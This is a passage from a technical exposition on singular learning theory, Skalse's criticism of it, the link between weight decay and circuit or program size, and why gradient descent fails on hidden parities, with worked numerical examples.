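Here w0 is a best setting of the weights. The first term is the loss from predicting with w0 from the start, and the other terms are the extra loss from having to learn it. The λ·log n term comes from the volume of weights that do nearly as well as w0. Over n examples, weights whose loss is much more than 1/n above the best give the labels a much lower probability, so they hardly affect the average. Weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the best make up roughly n^(−λ) of the prior, and the negative logarithm of that share is λ·log n.

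At n = 10,000, log n is 9.21, so the complexity term is about 4.6 nats for w² and 2.3 for w⁴. Computing the integrals exactly, without sampling noise, gives 4.7 and 2.4, so the remainder is about 0.1 nats in both cases.

The formula also shows how well the learner predicts. When n increases by one, the free energy grows by the loss on the next example, and λ·log n grows by about λ/n. The expected excess loss on a fresh example is therefore about λ/n. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) presents this result and the theorem's conditions, which are that the data are independent draws from one distribution that the model can represent, and that the loss is a real-analytic (strongly smooth) function of the weights.

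### Why networks cost less than their number of weights

If a model has a single best setting of its d weights and the loss rises quadratically in every direction around that setting, each weight adds 1/2 to λ, so λ = d/2. This is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing statistical models. Neural networks don't meet these conditions because many settings of their weights compute the same function. Such models are called singular, and their λ is at most d/2 and often much smaller.

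The simplest network that shows this has two weights in a row and computes a·b·x. If the target is the constant 0, the excess loss is proportional to a²b². Levine works through the loss a²b² on the square where both weights run from −1 to 1. The loss is zero when either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross, and λ is 1/2 with multiplicity 2. Settings with loss below ε = 0.0001 fill 5.6% of the square. With the loss a² + b², for which λ = 1, they would fill 0.008%.

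The same effect means that surplus units add little complexity. In the earlier example of a teacher with three hidden units and a student with 1,000, matching the teacher constrained 1,030 of the student's 11,000 weights and left the rest free. If each constrained weight is off by at most δ, the squared error is at most of order δ², so λ is at most 1,030/2 = 515, compared with 5,500 for a regular model with 11,000 weights. Each constrained weight now adds at most (1/2)·log n nats to the complexity instead of a fixed 1.58 bits, so its contribution is finite but grows with the amount of data.

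Researchers know the exact λ for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists deep linear networks and certain networks with one hidden layer, and derives a new upper bound for one-hidden-layer networks with analytic activation functions.

For other networks, Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. They start from trained weights w* and draw nearby weights with probability proportional to exp(−n·β·L_n(w)), where β = 1/log n, adding a term that keeps the samples close to w*. The estimate is n·β times the average increase in loss. For the loss w², the samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average of n·β·w² is 1/2. For w⁴, the same calculation gives 1/4.

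Lau and colleagues found the method accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the correct value is known from theory. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with a lower estimated λ and better test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. λ therefore reflects differences between the trained networks that training loss doesn't, but the experiment doesn't establish that a lower λ caused the better accuracy.

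*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses a test network that multiplies its input by two matrices, with a narrow layer of r units between them. If input and output both have 100 dimensions, the network has 200r weights. Inserting any invertible r × r matrix and its inverse between the two matrices changes the weights but not the function. This leaves r² directions free, and λ is half the number that remain, r(200 − r)/2. At r = 50, λ is 3,750, while half the number of weights is 5,000. The estimates of λ follow a quadratic curve in r. Here at least, λ measures a recognisable kind of simplicity, the rank of the matrix the network computes.

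### A bound for inputs from a different distribution

Watanabe's theorem assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and λ depends on that distribution. A weight that affects the output only on inputs that never occur in training adds nothing to λ. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) stresses that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in different ways, and so generalise differently.

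Bushnaq's bound in *From SLT to AIT* drops the assumption. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over real-valued weights sees N inputs from any source and predicts a binary label for each. Its total loss in bits is −log2 of the average probability that weights drawn from the prior assign to all N labels together.

Now choose any reference setting w* and any tolerance ε. Let A be the set of weights whose log2-probability differs from that of w* by at most ε for every possible input and both labels. Let C be −log2 of the share of the prior that A fills. Ignoring all weights outside A can only lower the average probability, so the loss computed from A alone is an upper bound. Every weight setting in A gives each label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives it, and so gives the N labels together at least 2^(−Nε) times as much. Taking logarithms,

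total loss ≤ C + N·ε + total loss of w*.

The derivation does not use the distribution of the inputs. It follows the same argument as the mixture bound, but with a small region of weight space in place of a single predictor from a list. The tolerance is necessary because the set of weights that match w* exactly may have zero volume.

The bound holds for every ε, so we can choose the ε that minimises it. Suppose C = 100·log2(1/ε) and N = 10,000. The best ε is then about 0.014, which gives 611 bits for C and 144 for N·ε. The learner loses at most about 756 bits more than w*, or 0.076 bits per label. With more data, the best ε is smaller.

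### What the stronger demand costs

The standard volume includes every weight setting whose loss is within ε on average. A weight setting belongs to A only if it agrees within ε on every input and for both labels, so A is usually much smaller.

The requirement about labels increases the measured complexity even when there are no inputs. Suppose a model predicts label 1 with probability 1/2 + w, where w is uniform between −1/4 and 1/4, and the reference is w = 0. At ε = 0.0001 bits, the average excess loss is within ε when |w| is below 0.0059, which is 2.4% of the range and corresponds to a complexity of 5.4 bits. For Bushnaq's set, |w| has to be below 0.000035, which corresponds to 12.8 bits. A small w raises the log-probability of one label about as much as it lowers that of the other. These changes cancel in the average, leaving a term in w², but the bound has to hold for each label separately.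 The volume therefore shrinks like ε instead of √ε, which doubles the exponent from 1/2 to 1.

This part of the penalty is avoidable if w* gives exactly the true label probabilities. In that case, averaging over the labels first and applying Jensen's inequality gives the same form of bound for a larger set, in which the expected excess loss is at most ε on every input, and this restores the exponent of 1/2.

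A bound that covers a change of distribution is larger mainly because it requires agreement on every input. For example, a classifier might have 1,000 weights, each with its own quadratic effect on the loss, of which 400 matter only for indoor pictures. If all the training pictures are outdoors, the standard λ is 300. Requiring agreement on every picture brings in all 1,000 weights and raises the value to 500. At ε = 1/10,000, the difference is 200 × ln(1/ε), or about 1,840 nats. The learner incurs this extra loss only once indoor pictures arrive, but a bound that covers the periods before and after must include it from the start.

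The difference does not always appear in λ. If one training picture in a million is indoors, all 1,000 weights affect the average loss, and both coefficients are 500. But errors on indoor pictures count a millionth as much in the average, so each indoor weight has a tolerance a thousand times wider. Once ε is well below one in a million, requiring agreement on every picture adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, for each of the 400 indoor weights, which changes the constant c but not the exponent.

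In the corrected version of *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq presumes that C is at least as large as its standard counterpart and leaves open how much larger it tends to be. He also notes that C can be made smaller by leaving inputs that will certainly never occur, such as images above some brightness, out of the definition of A.

### The learning coefficient and Solomonoff's code length

Troiani and Murfet's sampler, the single program that imitates a Bayesian model, connects the two theories, because Watanabe's formula gives the model's log probability. For data drawn independently from a source that meets Watanabe's conditions, Troiani and Murfet conclude that

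−log M(data) ≤ n·L_n(w0) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + a bounded remainder,

where M is the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to the data. The left-hand side is the length, in nats, of the ideal code based on M. The remainder includes the length of a program that describes the architecture and the prior. It doesn't include a description of the weights, because the sampler draws them at random. The information about the weights appears in λ·log n, as the cost of hitting a good region by chance.

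The inequality holds in only one direction because M sums the contributions of all programs, and those other than the sampler can only increase M and shorten the code. Suppose a biased coin lands heads a quarter of the time. A Bayesian learner that has to estimate the bias has λ = 1/2, so the λ log n term adds about 4.6 nats to its code length for 10,000 tosses and 6.9 nats for a million. A program with the number 1/4 written into it adds only its own length, however many tosses follow. For long enough data, Solomonoff's mixture therefore gives a shorter code than any bound with a log n term.

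A code restricted to the model class allows fewer such shortcuts. A 2025 construction by Einar Urdshals and colleagues, which inspired Troiani and Murfet, first transmits a description of one distribution in the class and then the data encoded with that distribution. Its excess length equals λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n plus a bounded remainder for every source in the class. So λ measures description length when the data are encoded using distributions from the model class. A low λ guarantees a fairly short code for the data, but a short program may exist even when λ is high.

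### Skalse's criticism

The best-known objection to the theory also rests on the dependence on the model. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that the theory doesn't explain why networks generalise well from small data sets. A network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of digits predicts new digits well, whereas one would expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points to predict badly. Skalse points out that Watanabe's theorems cover suitable polynomial models as well as networks, so they can't by themselves account for the difference.

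His main argument is that λ depends on the parameter-function map as well as the function, and a model can give a low λ to a function that nobody would call simple. His example is a degree-four polynomial with 15 weights, in which each coefficient is a product of one to five weights. A product of weights has λ = 1/2 for any number of factors, so λ is actually 5/2 for every function in this model, and only the multiplicity differs.

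A small model shows how this measure of complexity depends on parameterisation. Let f(x) = a³ + b·x⁴, and suppose the only training example is f(1) = 1. The constant function 1 fits (a = 1, b = 0), and so does x⁴ (a = 0, b = 1). If the true function is the constant, a small change in a changes a³ in proportion, so the squared error grows quadratically in both weights and λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the true function is x⁴, the squared error grows only as a⁶ when a moves away from 0, so λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. At n = 10,000, the complexity term λ ln n is 9.2 nats for the constant and 6.1 for x⁴, so the model is biased towards x⁴. If we cube b instead of a, the two values swap. Watanabe's theorems hold for both versions but don't indicate which one suits real tasks.

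Skalse called the theory's guarantee of good predictions a "Bayesian sleight of hand", because the guarantee is relative to a prior implicit in the model. The guarantee does not explain why that prior suits the problems people care about.

Murfet accepted most of this in the comments. He separated the puzzle into two questions. One is how a model with too many weights can generalise at all, and he thought the theory came close to answering it. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, and on this he considered the known results about λ far from sufficient. Skalse replied that he couldn't have described his own criticism better. Murfet did maintain that the theory makes the harder question more precise. If we draw one network at random from the posterior, its expected loss is about

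L0 + (λ + ν)/n,

where L0 is roughly the best achievable loss and ν is a second constant, the singular fluctuation. The question then becomes why all three numbers are low for networks on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was a real reduction but expected more progress from studying the parameter-function map directly.

In another reply, Jesse Hoogland argued that networks differ from the polynomial because the polynomial has the same symmetries at every setting of its weights, while a network has additional ones that appear only where its function is simple. For example, a ReLU network with one input computes a chain of straight segments. When two neighbouring segments line up, the point where they meet can move along the line without changing the output. Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to the theory, also thought the example of the polynomial was pathological and expected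 λ to correlate reasonably well with Kolmogorov complexity in practice. Skalse thought this was very likely true of neural networks, but his point was that the mathematics of the theory doesn't imply it.

One commenter sketched a version of the surplus-unit argument, in which a learner trained on data from a narrower network has spare neurons, which lower λ. This supplies some of what Skalse found missing, because it uses a network's actual parameter-function map. Skalse replied that the argument only helps if narrow networks are a good match for the world. That is correct, but any explanation of generalisation needs some assumption about the tasks, and this one at least specifies a definite class of targets.

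Skalse's own explanation has a related gap. He combined the popular argument that simple functions fill most of weight space with the claim that training roughly samples from the weights that fit the training data, though whether SGD does so is a separate question. Another commenter replied that an upper bound on the probability of complex functions holds for every parameter-function map with a simple description, including those of polynomials. The bound therefore can't explain why networks give a high probability to more of the useful simple functions than other models do.

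### Finite data, worst-case volume and circuit size

Skalse also objected that results for unlimited data explain little, since classical theory already guarantees that, with unlimited data, any learner that minimises training error over a class of limited capacity will predict well. Murfet said that how much data is needed before the formula applies is an empirical question, and reported that the formula had worked surprisingly well in a toy model with fairly small datasets.

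The formula can be inaccurate at finite n, even for a model with one weight. For example, let the excess loss be w⁴ + w²/1,000,000. The quadratic term dominates very close to zero, so λ = 1/2 and the formula gives 4.6 nats at n = 10,000. The actual value is 2.4 nats, the same as for w⁴ alone, because the quadratic term is too small to matter until n reaches about 10¹². The theorem still holds because the remainder is bounded, but here the remainder is about half the size of the main term. The approximation may be worse for an overparametrised network, because the theorem fixes the model and lets n grow without limit, while in practice the number of weights often exceeds n.

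Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, prove bounds that hold at finite n. Their learner weights each setting by its prior probability times an exponential of minus its training loss, and they need conditions on how widely the loss varies. The main quantity in the bound is

−(1/n) · log [average of exp(−n·R(w)/B) over the prior],

where R(w) is the excess loss on fresh data and B is a constant. This is a smoothed version of the volume at a scale of about 1/n, and λ enters when one evaluates it. They apply the method to ReLU networks and to filling in the missing entries of a matrix. For large networks, the missing result is an explicit bound on the remainder in Watanabe's formula when n is smaller than the number of weights. A family of ordinary networks in which the remainder grows as fast as λ·log n at those sizes would show that λ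 is the wrong summary there.

Nobody has yet measured Bushnaq's worst-case volume in a real network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) comes closest in method, because it estimates the volume itself at a chosen tolerance, instead of the exponent, and needs few samples. But its tolerance applies to the average disagreement between two networks, so rare inputs hardly affect the estimate. Measuring the worst-case volume would require searching all possible inputs for each change to the weights, and a search that missed the worst input would overestimate the volume. Bushnaq asks whether C grows like λ′·log2(1/ε) for some new coefficient λ′, and whether the sampling method used for λ can estimate λ′. The seven-bit networks of Mingard and colleagues would be a good place to start, because a computer can check all 128 possible inputs.

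The relation between λ and circuit size is even less settled. For a network whose output is rounded to one bit, a slight change in the weights usually leaves every answer the same, so the weights that compute a given Boolean function f typically fill a region of positive volume, P(f). If the loss is the fraction of wrong answers, V(ε) stops shrinking once ε is smaller than the loss from one wrong answer, so λ is 0 for every such function. A circuit prior is a claim about P(f), so in this setting all the information about circuits is in the constant c, not in λ.

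With smooth outputs, λ can distinguish between functions, and the surplus-unit calculation shows that functions with small shallow circuits have a low λ. Such circuits translate into narrow networks, and a function with a narrow network has a λ well below half the number of weights. No theorem shows the converse, that a function with a low λ has a small circuit. A low λ could also come from an accident of the architecture, like the cube in a³ + b·x⁴. A proof would have to bound the circuit size of a function, up to a small error, in terms of its λ in a standard architecture. A family of functions whose λ stays small while their smallest circuits grow faster than any polynomial would refute the converse.

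## Small weights as a route to small circuits

Bayesian learning averages over all the weight settings that fit the data, whereas an engineer trains a single network and usually pushes it towards small weights. The standard method is weight decay, which in its simplest form adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Three recent theorems concern the smallest weights that compute a given function, rather than the posterior. Depending on the architecture, the size of these weights reflects the function's shortest formula, smallest circuit or shortest program. The network with the smallest weights need not resemble a typical one. For example, Musat's theorem has no counterpart for random weights.

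### Two layers and the shortest formula

The simplest of the three results is exact and concerns the network in Mingard's thesis whose settings correspond to DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs). The network has one hidden layer, with incoming weights of −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden unit computes one of the ANDs. For x1 AND NOT x2, the unit computes x1 − x2, which is positive only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The output unit takes the OR of the hidden units and can also reverse the answer. Each nonzero incoming weight therefore represents a literal, which is one appearance of a variable or its negation. The smallest possible sum of squared first-layer weights equals the number of literals in the function's shortest DNF.

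In the three-bit table from the first section, this rule picks the wrong function. The rival, (x1 OR x2) AND NOT x3, is the negation of x3 OR (NOT x1 AND NOT x2), which has three literals. The target, x1 XOR x2, needs four, whether or not it is negated. Every other function that fits the five examples needs more than three, so the smallest network computes the rival and gets all three unseen inputs wrong. Adding the example 110 with label 0 corrects this, because the shortest formula that fits all six examples has four literals and computes the target.

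More data doesn't always make the smallest network generalise correctly. Written as an OR of ANDs, the parity of k bits takes k·2^(k−1) literals, which is 32 for four bits and 448 for seven. Suppose the learner has seen 127 of the 128 answers for seven-bit parity. A formula that gets the last answer wrong needs only 441 literals, because the error either removes an AND of seven literals or lets seven ANDs drop one literal each. The smallest network therefore gets the last input wrong.

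Mingard's experiments on seven-bit inputs are consistent with this. One learner was a random search that favoured low training error and small weights. On parities of up to four bits, it did nearly as well as an oracle that found the shortest fitting formula by exhaustive search. On four-bit parity, it recovered the minimal formula, which has eight ANDs. On seven-bit parity, however, test accuracy fell as the training set grew. None of these learners used gradient descent, which doesn't apply directly to discrete weights.

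### How circuit size grows with accuracy

A circuit of XOR gates builds up a parity from intermediate results, which a network with one hidden layer can't do. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) relates the weights of deep networks to circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. The networks compute real numbers, while the circuits read and write numbers as binary digits, so a circuit can only approximate a network. Let C(f, ε) be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that approximates a function f with a root-mean-square error of at most ε.

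Jacot fixes an exponent γ and measures f by the smallest number M for which

C(f, ε) ≤ (M/ε)^γ

at every ε. With γ = 3, each halving of the error allows eight times as many gates. The main results concern exponents above 2. Jacot calls this regime "harder than Monte Carlo", because estimating an average to accuracy ε by random sampling takes about 1/ε² samples.

In this regime, the set of functions with M ≤ 1 is convex up to a constant, meaning that if f1, …, fm all have M ≤ 1, their average has M at most a constant that depends on γ but not on m. This is surprising because a circuit that computes all m functions and then averages them is about m times as large as a circuit for one.

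The proof removes the factor m by averaging a random sample of the functions. Computing 1/ε² of them to full accuracy would still take too many gates, so the proof splits each function into a coarse approximation and a series of corrections, each about half the size of the one before. The finest corrections need the largest circuits, but their values are small, so a few samples are enough to estimate their average. With γ = 4, each coarser level uses 8 times as many samples and circuits 16 times smaller, so it takes half as many gates. All the levels together therefore take less than twice as many gates as the finest one. If γ is below 2, the coarse levels use most of the gates and the total is around 1/ε², which is more than (1/ε)^γ. Since the error is small on average over random samples, at least one sample has an error that small. The finished circuit uses that fixed sample, so it involves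 no randomness.

Convexity is useful because in a convex problem, a solution that no small change improves is the best overall. Here convexity holds only approximately, and for functions rather than weights.

Jacot argues that real tasks lie well inside this regime. A version of Barak's counting argument implies that functions with bounded M that fit N examples have a mean squared error of order N^(−2/(2+γ)), up to logarithms. The error of large language models has fallen roughly as N^(−0.095), and matching the exponents gives a γ of about 19 (Jacot writes 18). This evidence is indirect, because a learner that used its data inefficiently would improve just as slowly on a task with a much smaller γ.

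### Pruning a network into a circuit

Jacot's theorem is about residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers instead of replacing the list. The simplest version of the weight measure is

R = |θ1|·g1 + |θ2|·g2 + …,

where g_i is the typical size of the derivative of the output with respect to the weight θ_i. A large weight adds nothing to R if the output doesn't depend on it.

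If R is small, most connections can be removed. One can prune the network by replacing each weight θ_i with θ_i·P_i/q_i, where P_i is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean q_i. This leaves each weight unchanged on average. When q_i is small, P_i is usually zero and the connection disappears; otherwise the weight grows to compensate. To first order, the squared error in the output is the sum of (|θ_i|·g_i)²/q_i, and the expected number of surviving connections is at most the sum of the q_i. Choosing q_i = |θ_i|·g_i·R/ε² gives an error of ε and makes this bound R²/ε².

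Suppose a network has a million weights and |θ_i|·g_i is 0.00001 for each, so R = 10. For an error of 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough. Each weight has about a 1% chance of surviving, and the survivors become 100 times larger. A network with ten times as many weights, each contributing a tenth as much, has the same R and can be pruned to the same number of connections.

Each surviving connection needs one multiplication and one addition, which take a number of gates that depends only on the number of digits. So a network with a small R has a circuit of roughly R²/ε² gates, however wide it was before pruning.

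The error formula ignores interactions between weights that change at the same time. To prove the bound rigorously, Jacot uses a more cautious measure, based on the largest value each unit can take and the most that later layers can amplify a change. This measure is harder to compute, but the bound keeps the same form, with an exponent that can be arbitrarily close to 2.

### Why the recovered circuit may be the square of the smallest

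Jacot handles the reverse direction by turning a circuit into a network. With bits written as −1 and 1, AND becomes the minimum of two numbers, OR the maximum, and NOT a change of sign. Changing one intermediate value then changes the output by at most the same amount, so each gate adds a bounded amount to R. A circuit with s gates becomes a network whose R is of order s, multiplied by at most the square root of the number of layers.

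Pruning that network gives a circuit of about s² gates, not s. For example, the parity of 1,000 bits can be computed with about 4,000 AND, OR and NOT gates. Ignoring constants and the factor for depth, the network with the smallest R that fits the data then has an R of at most 4,000, so it prunes to a circuit of at most 16 million gates. By the earlier counting argument, a learner that finds a fitting circuit of 4,000 gates is 99% accurate after about 7 million examples. For 16 million gates, the same argument requires about 55 billion examples.

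The full theorem also covers functions that need larger networks for greater accuracy. If the required R grows like ε^(1−ω) for some ω above 1, pruning gives circuits of about ε^(−2ω) gates. Conversely, if circuits of about ε^(−ω) gates approximate a function, then networks with an R of order ε^(1−ω) do too. With ω = 3 and ε = 0.1, converting a circuit of 1,000 gates to a network and pruning it could therefore give a circuit of a million gates.

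Both halves of the theorem also involve smoothness. A step function has a tiny circuit, but a network with a small R can't jump, so it can't match the step everywhere. The half that turns circuits into networks also requires the circuit to be accurate on every input, not just on average.

Jacot thinks the square may reflect a real difference between circuits and networks. A small R forces every intermediate value to respond smoothly, whereas the best circuits for two different accuracies may have nothing in common. The gap between the exponents is much smaller for targets that are chains of smooth functions. If each function in the chain has 20 inputs and four derivatives, the best possible exponent is 20/4 = 5. Jacot's bound for networks gives 23/4 = 5.75, compared with 10 in the worst case.

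### Looped transformers and the shortest program

For looped transformers, which can imitate any computer, the natural comparison is with programs instead of circuits. As before, Musat takes every weight to be a multiple of a fixed step δ. Let S be the sum of |θ_i|^p divided by δ^p, where p = 2 corresponds to ordinary weight decay. No nonzero weight is smaller than δ, so S is at least the number of nonzero weights. Musat's theorem is that

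smallest S that computes f ≈ K(f) / log2 K(f),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) goes to infinity.

We can turn weights into a program by listing them. If k weights are nonzero, at most about k units remain after we delete those with only zero weights. Each nonzero weight then takes about log2 k bits for its position, plus a few bits for its value. Adding a fixed program that simulates the transformer gives K(f) ≤ S·log2 S plus a term of order S, so S can't be much less than K/log2 K.

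The other reduction has to store K bits in K/log2 K weights, each with only a few possible values. Musat stores the information in the positions of the nonzero weights. There are at least (b²/k)^k ways to place k nonzero entries in a b × b matrix, so their positions can store at least k·log2(b²/k) bits. About 11b more weights read the matrix, one entry per loop, using one pointer for the row and another for the column. They write the program into the network's memory, and a fixed set of weights that simulates a universal computer runs it. Long running times don't increase S, because looping adds no weights.

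The two reductions agree only for enormous programs. For a program of a million bits, K/log2 K is about 50,000, but the matrix in Musat's proof has about 375,000 nonzero entries. The number of entries is within a factor of two of K/log2 K only for programs longer than about 10^13 bits. Fine-grained weights make the problem worse. About 9b of the reader's weights have size 1, and if δ = 0.01, each of these adds as much to the sum of squares as 10,000 stored entries. Together they add more than the stored program does until it is longer than 2^90,000 bits. A better construction could improve these numbers, but at realistic sizes the more useful half of the theorem is that small weights imply a fairly short program.

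Generalisation needs only that half. There are few short programs, so Barak's counting argument applies to them. If a network fits n examples without error and halts on every input, then with high probability its error rate is at most about (S·log2 S + C·S)/n, where C is a constant. The total number of weights doesn't appear in this bound. With S = 10,000 and the C term left out, bringing the bound down to 10% takes about 1.3 million examples.

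### How strong weight decay should be

Musat also works out when weight decay acts as a good compressor. One way to transmit the training labels is to send a function and then whatever corrections its predictions need. The ideal choice of function minimises

ℓ(f) + K(f),

where ℓ(f) is the log loss on the whole training set in bits. Weight decay minimises ℓ(f) + c·S(f) for some coefficient c. Since S is about K/log2 K, the two penalties match if c is about log2 K.

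The exact condition is that c approaches log2 of the length of the shortest total description as that length goes to infinity. The function that weight decay selects then gives a total description whose length, divided by the shortest possible, approaches 1. This function may differ from the one that gives the shortest total description.

Nobody knows the length of the best description in advance, but a rough guess is enough to choose c, which should be about 20 for a million bits and about 30 for a billion. How the coefficient scales with the data matters more. S is multiplied by c when the objective sums the loss over all n examples, but engineers often average the loss instead, and the coefficient then has to shrink roughly as 1/n. If it stays fixed as the data set grows, it eventually penalises complexity far too heavily.

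### From the smallest network to a trained one

Applying these theorems in practice requires several further assumptions, starting with one about the penalty. Weight decay doesn't minimise Jacot's R. In a residual network, we can scale a unit's incoming weight v up and its outgoing weight w down by the same factor without changing the function, so the smallest sum of squares for that unit is 2|vw|. R is also proportional to |vw|, but it depends as well on the size of the unit's input and on how much its output affects the final answer. Musat's theorem, unlike Jacot's, covers the plain sum of squares, but only if nonzero weights have a minimum size. Without that restriction the equivalence fails, because a real-valued weight can store unlimited information in its digits. Musat also notes that modern training usually shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the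 loss.

The theorems also assume that training finds the global minimum, but finding the smallest circuit may be too hard. The minimum circuit size problem is to decide, given a function's complete table of 2^n answers and a number s, whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, so the problem is in NP. In March 2026, Jacot wrote that it was still unknown whether the problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP.

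The version of the problem more relevant to learning leaves most of the truth table blank, because training data cover only some of the inputs. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) lists this version as proven NP-hard under reductions that may use randomness. Finding the shortest DNF is also NP-hard, which makes finding Mingard's smallest network NP-hard too. An earlier hardness proof for the version with blanks relied on the exponential-time hypothesis. The blog Computational Complexity reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI proved this hypothesis false in October 2026, but the later NP-hardness proof doesn't depend on it.

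The refutation came with a faster algorithm for deciding whether a logical formula has a solution, but this algorithm doesn't make circuit search practical. The usual translation of circuit search into such a formula uses a variable for every gate on every example, which creates so many variables that the new algorithm is slower than trying every circuit. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that P versus NP was still open on 3 December, so nobody has ruled out a fast general method.

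Jacot's argument requires only an approximate minimum, which may be feasible to find even if the exact minimum is not. Cryptography gives a stronger reason to doubt that training can always find one. Suppose an efficient method could always find a circuit that fits the data and whose size is at most the square of the smallest possible. By the counting argument, it would learn every target that has a small circuit. But cryptographers design pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits but whose outputs no efficient method should be able to tell from random labels. If any of these functions are secure, no efficient training method can find a circuit within the square of the minimum size for every target.

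Convexity doesn't remove this obstacle. Jacot shows that, for sufficiently smooth functions, minimising M is roughly equivalent to fitting a weighted sum of building blocks, one for each possible circuit. A greedy method can add one circuit at a time, but finding the best circuit to add is itself a search over circuits. The method saves a lot of work when the target is a sum of simple parts. If the target is the sum of ten circuits with 30-bit descriptions, finding them one at a time takes about 11 billion trials, while finding all ten together takes 2^300. The method doesn't help with a hidden parity, because a circuit that leaves out even one relevant bit has no correlation with the label.

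Experiments suggest that ordinary training can end far from the smallest circuit. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026), the labels come from random five-layer logic circuits. Gradient descent's test accuracy showed no sign of reaching 100%, and it didn't improve suddenly as the amount of data increased. A constraint solver generalised well from limited data, but it considered only sparse networks with the same number of layers as the circuit. That restriction already favours the right answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of small weights.

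*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes another experiment in which a trained network departed from the shortest formula. The network had 16 hidden units and learned an AND of eight ORs, each of two variables, but represented it in a form closer to an OR of ANDs. Written out in full, that form has 256 ANDs and 2,048 literals. In Mingard's network, reversing the output would have reduced this to 16 literals. With only 16 hidden units, the trained network must have stored its version more compactly than the written formula. A single example can't establish whether that version also had the smallest weights.

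### What a proof about gradient descent would need

Jacot's plan for a proof starts with a better measure of the weights. The measure should be differentiable, so that gradient descent can reduce it, convex as a function of what the network computes, and bounded above and below in terms of circuit size. The simple R is differentiable and convex in this sense, but the pruning argument for it holds only to first order. The cautious version has rigorous bounds but is difficult to differentiate and only approximately convex. Even with a suitable measure, someone would still have to show that ordinary weight decay reduces it, or that training does so without any explicit penalty.

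The proof would then have to follow the training process. Jacot's preliminary work suggests that in very large networks, no barriers separate poor solutions from good ones. The main difficulty would be saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. A useful theorem would bound the number of training steps, the width and the number of examples by polynomials in the size of the target's smallest circuit. Proving only that gradient descent eventually leaves each saddle point is not enough, because on a hidden parity this could take exponentially long.

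If pseudorandom functions exist, such a theorem cannot cover every small circuit, so it would have to specify a class of targets. Jacot's candidates are sums and compositions of simple circuits. Earlier results suggest that the intermediate steps of a composition must correlate with the label to guide training. A positive result would prove that, for every target in such a class, gradient descent reaches an R within a polynomial factor of the smallest R that fits the data. The conjecture would fail for a class containing targets that gradient descent learns accurately, but with an R that grows faster than any polynomial in that smallest R.

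## Functions that gradient descent cannot learn

Gradient descent fails to find a hidden parity once the number of relevant bits is large. The core of the explanation is a short proof in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) that, for any network, the gradient of the loss hardly changes when one parity replaces another as the target.

### Why the gradient hardly depends on the target

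If bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity of a set S is the product χ_S(x) of the bits in S. The product of two different parities, χ_S and χ_T, is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the sets, because a bit in both appears twice and its square is 1. At least one bit belongs to only one set, so over random inputs the product is +1 as often as −1 and averages to zero. Different parities are therefore uncorrelated, even if their sets differ in a single bit.

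Suppose we train a network f on the squared loss ½(f(x) − χ_S(x))². Let g_j(x) be the derivative of the network's output with respect to weight j. The gradient for that weight is

[average of f(x)·g_j(x)] − [average of χ_S(x)·g_j(x)].

Only the second average involves the target, and it is the correlation between g_j and the target parity. A single function can't correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated ones. By Bessel's inequality, which is a version of Pythagoras's theorem for functions, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most its own average square. If there are M candidate parities, the mean of the squared correlations is therefore at most the average of g_j² divided by M. Adding up over all the weights gives

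mean squared size of the target-dependent part ≤ G²/M,

where G² is the average squared length of the list of derivatives g_1, g_2, … The depth, width and current weights of the network affect the bound only through G.

A hidden parity of 5 bits out of 50 has M = 2,118,760 candidates, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/√M, or about G/1,456. Estimating the gradient from b random examples gives a sampling error of order G/√b. This error shrinks to the size of the target-dependent part only when b reaches about 2.1 million, whether in one batch or over many steps near the same weights. By the counting argument in the first section, about 31 examples are enough to determine the target.

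If the hidden subset can have any size, M is 2^50 and the ratio is one to 34 million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this version of the problem on networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, where d is the number of bits. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing within a reasonable time. With 30 bits the signal is at most about 1/33,000 of G. Ordinary computer arithmetic can represent a number that small, so sampling error is a more likely obstacle here than rounding.

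### From a weak signal to a failed training run

The bound holds at any fixed setting of the weights, but training changes the weights and might happen to reach a setting where the gradient reveals much more about the target. To rule this out, the argument assumes that the learner receives each gradient only to within an error τ. At a given step, the fraction of candidates whose gradient differs from the average gradient by more than τ is at most G²/(τ²·M). For the other candidates, the learner may receive the average gradient, which carries no information about the target.

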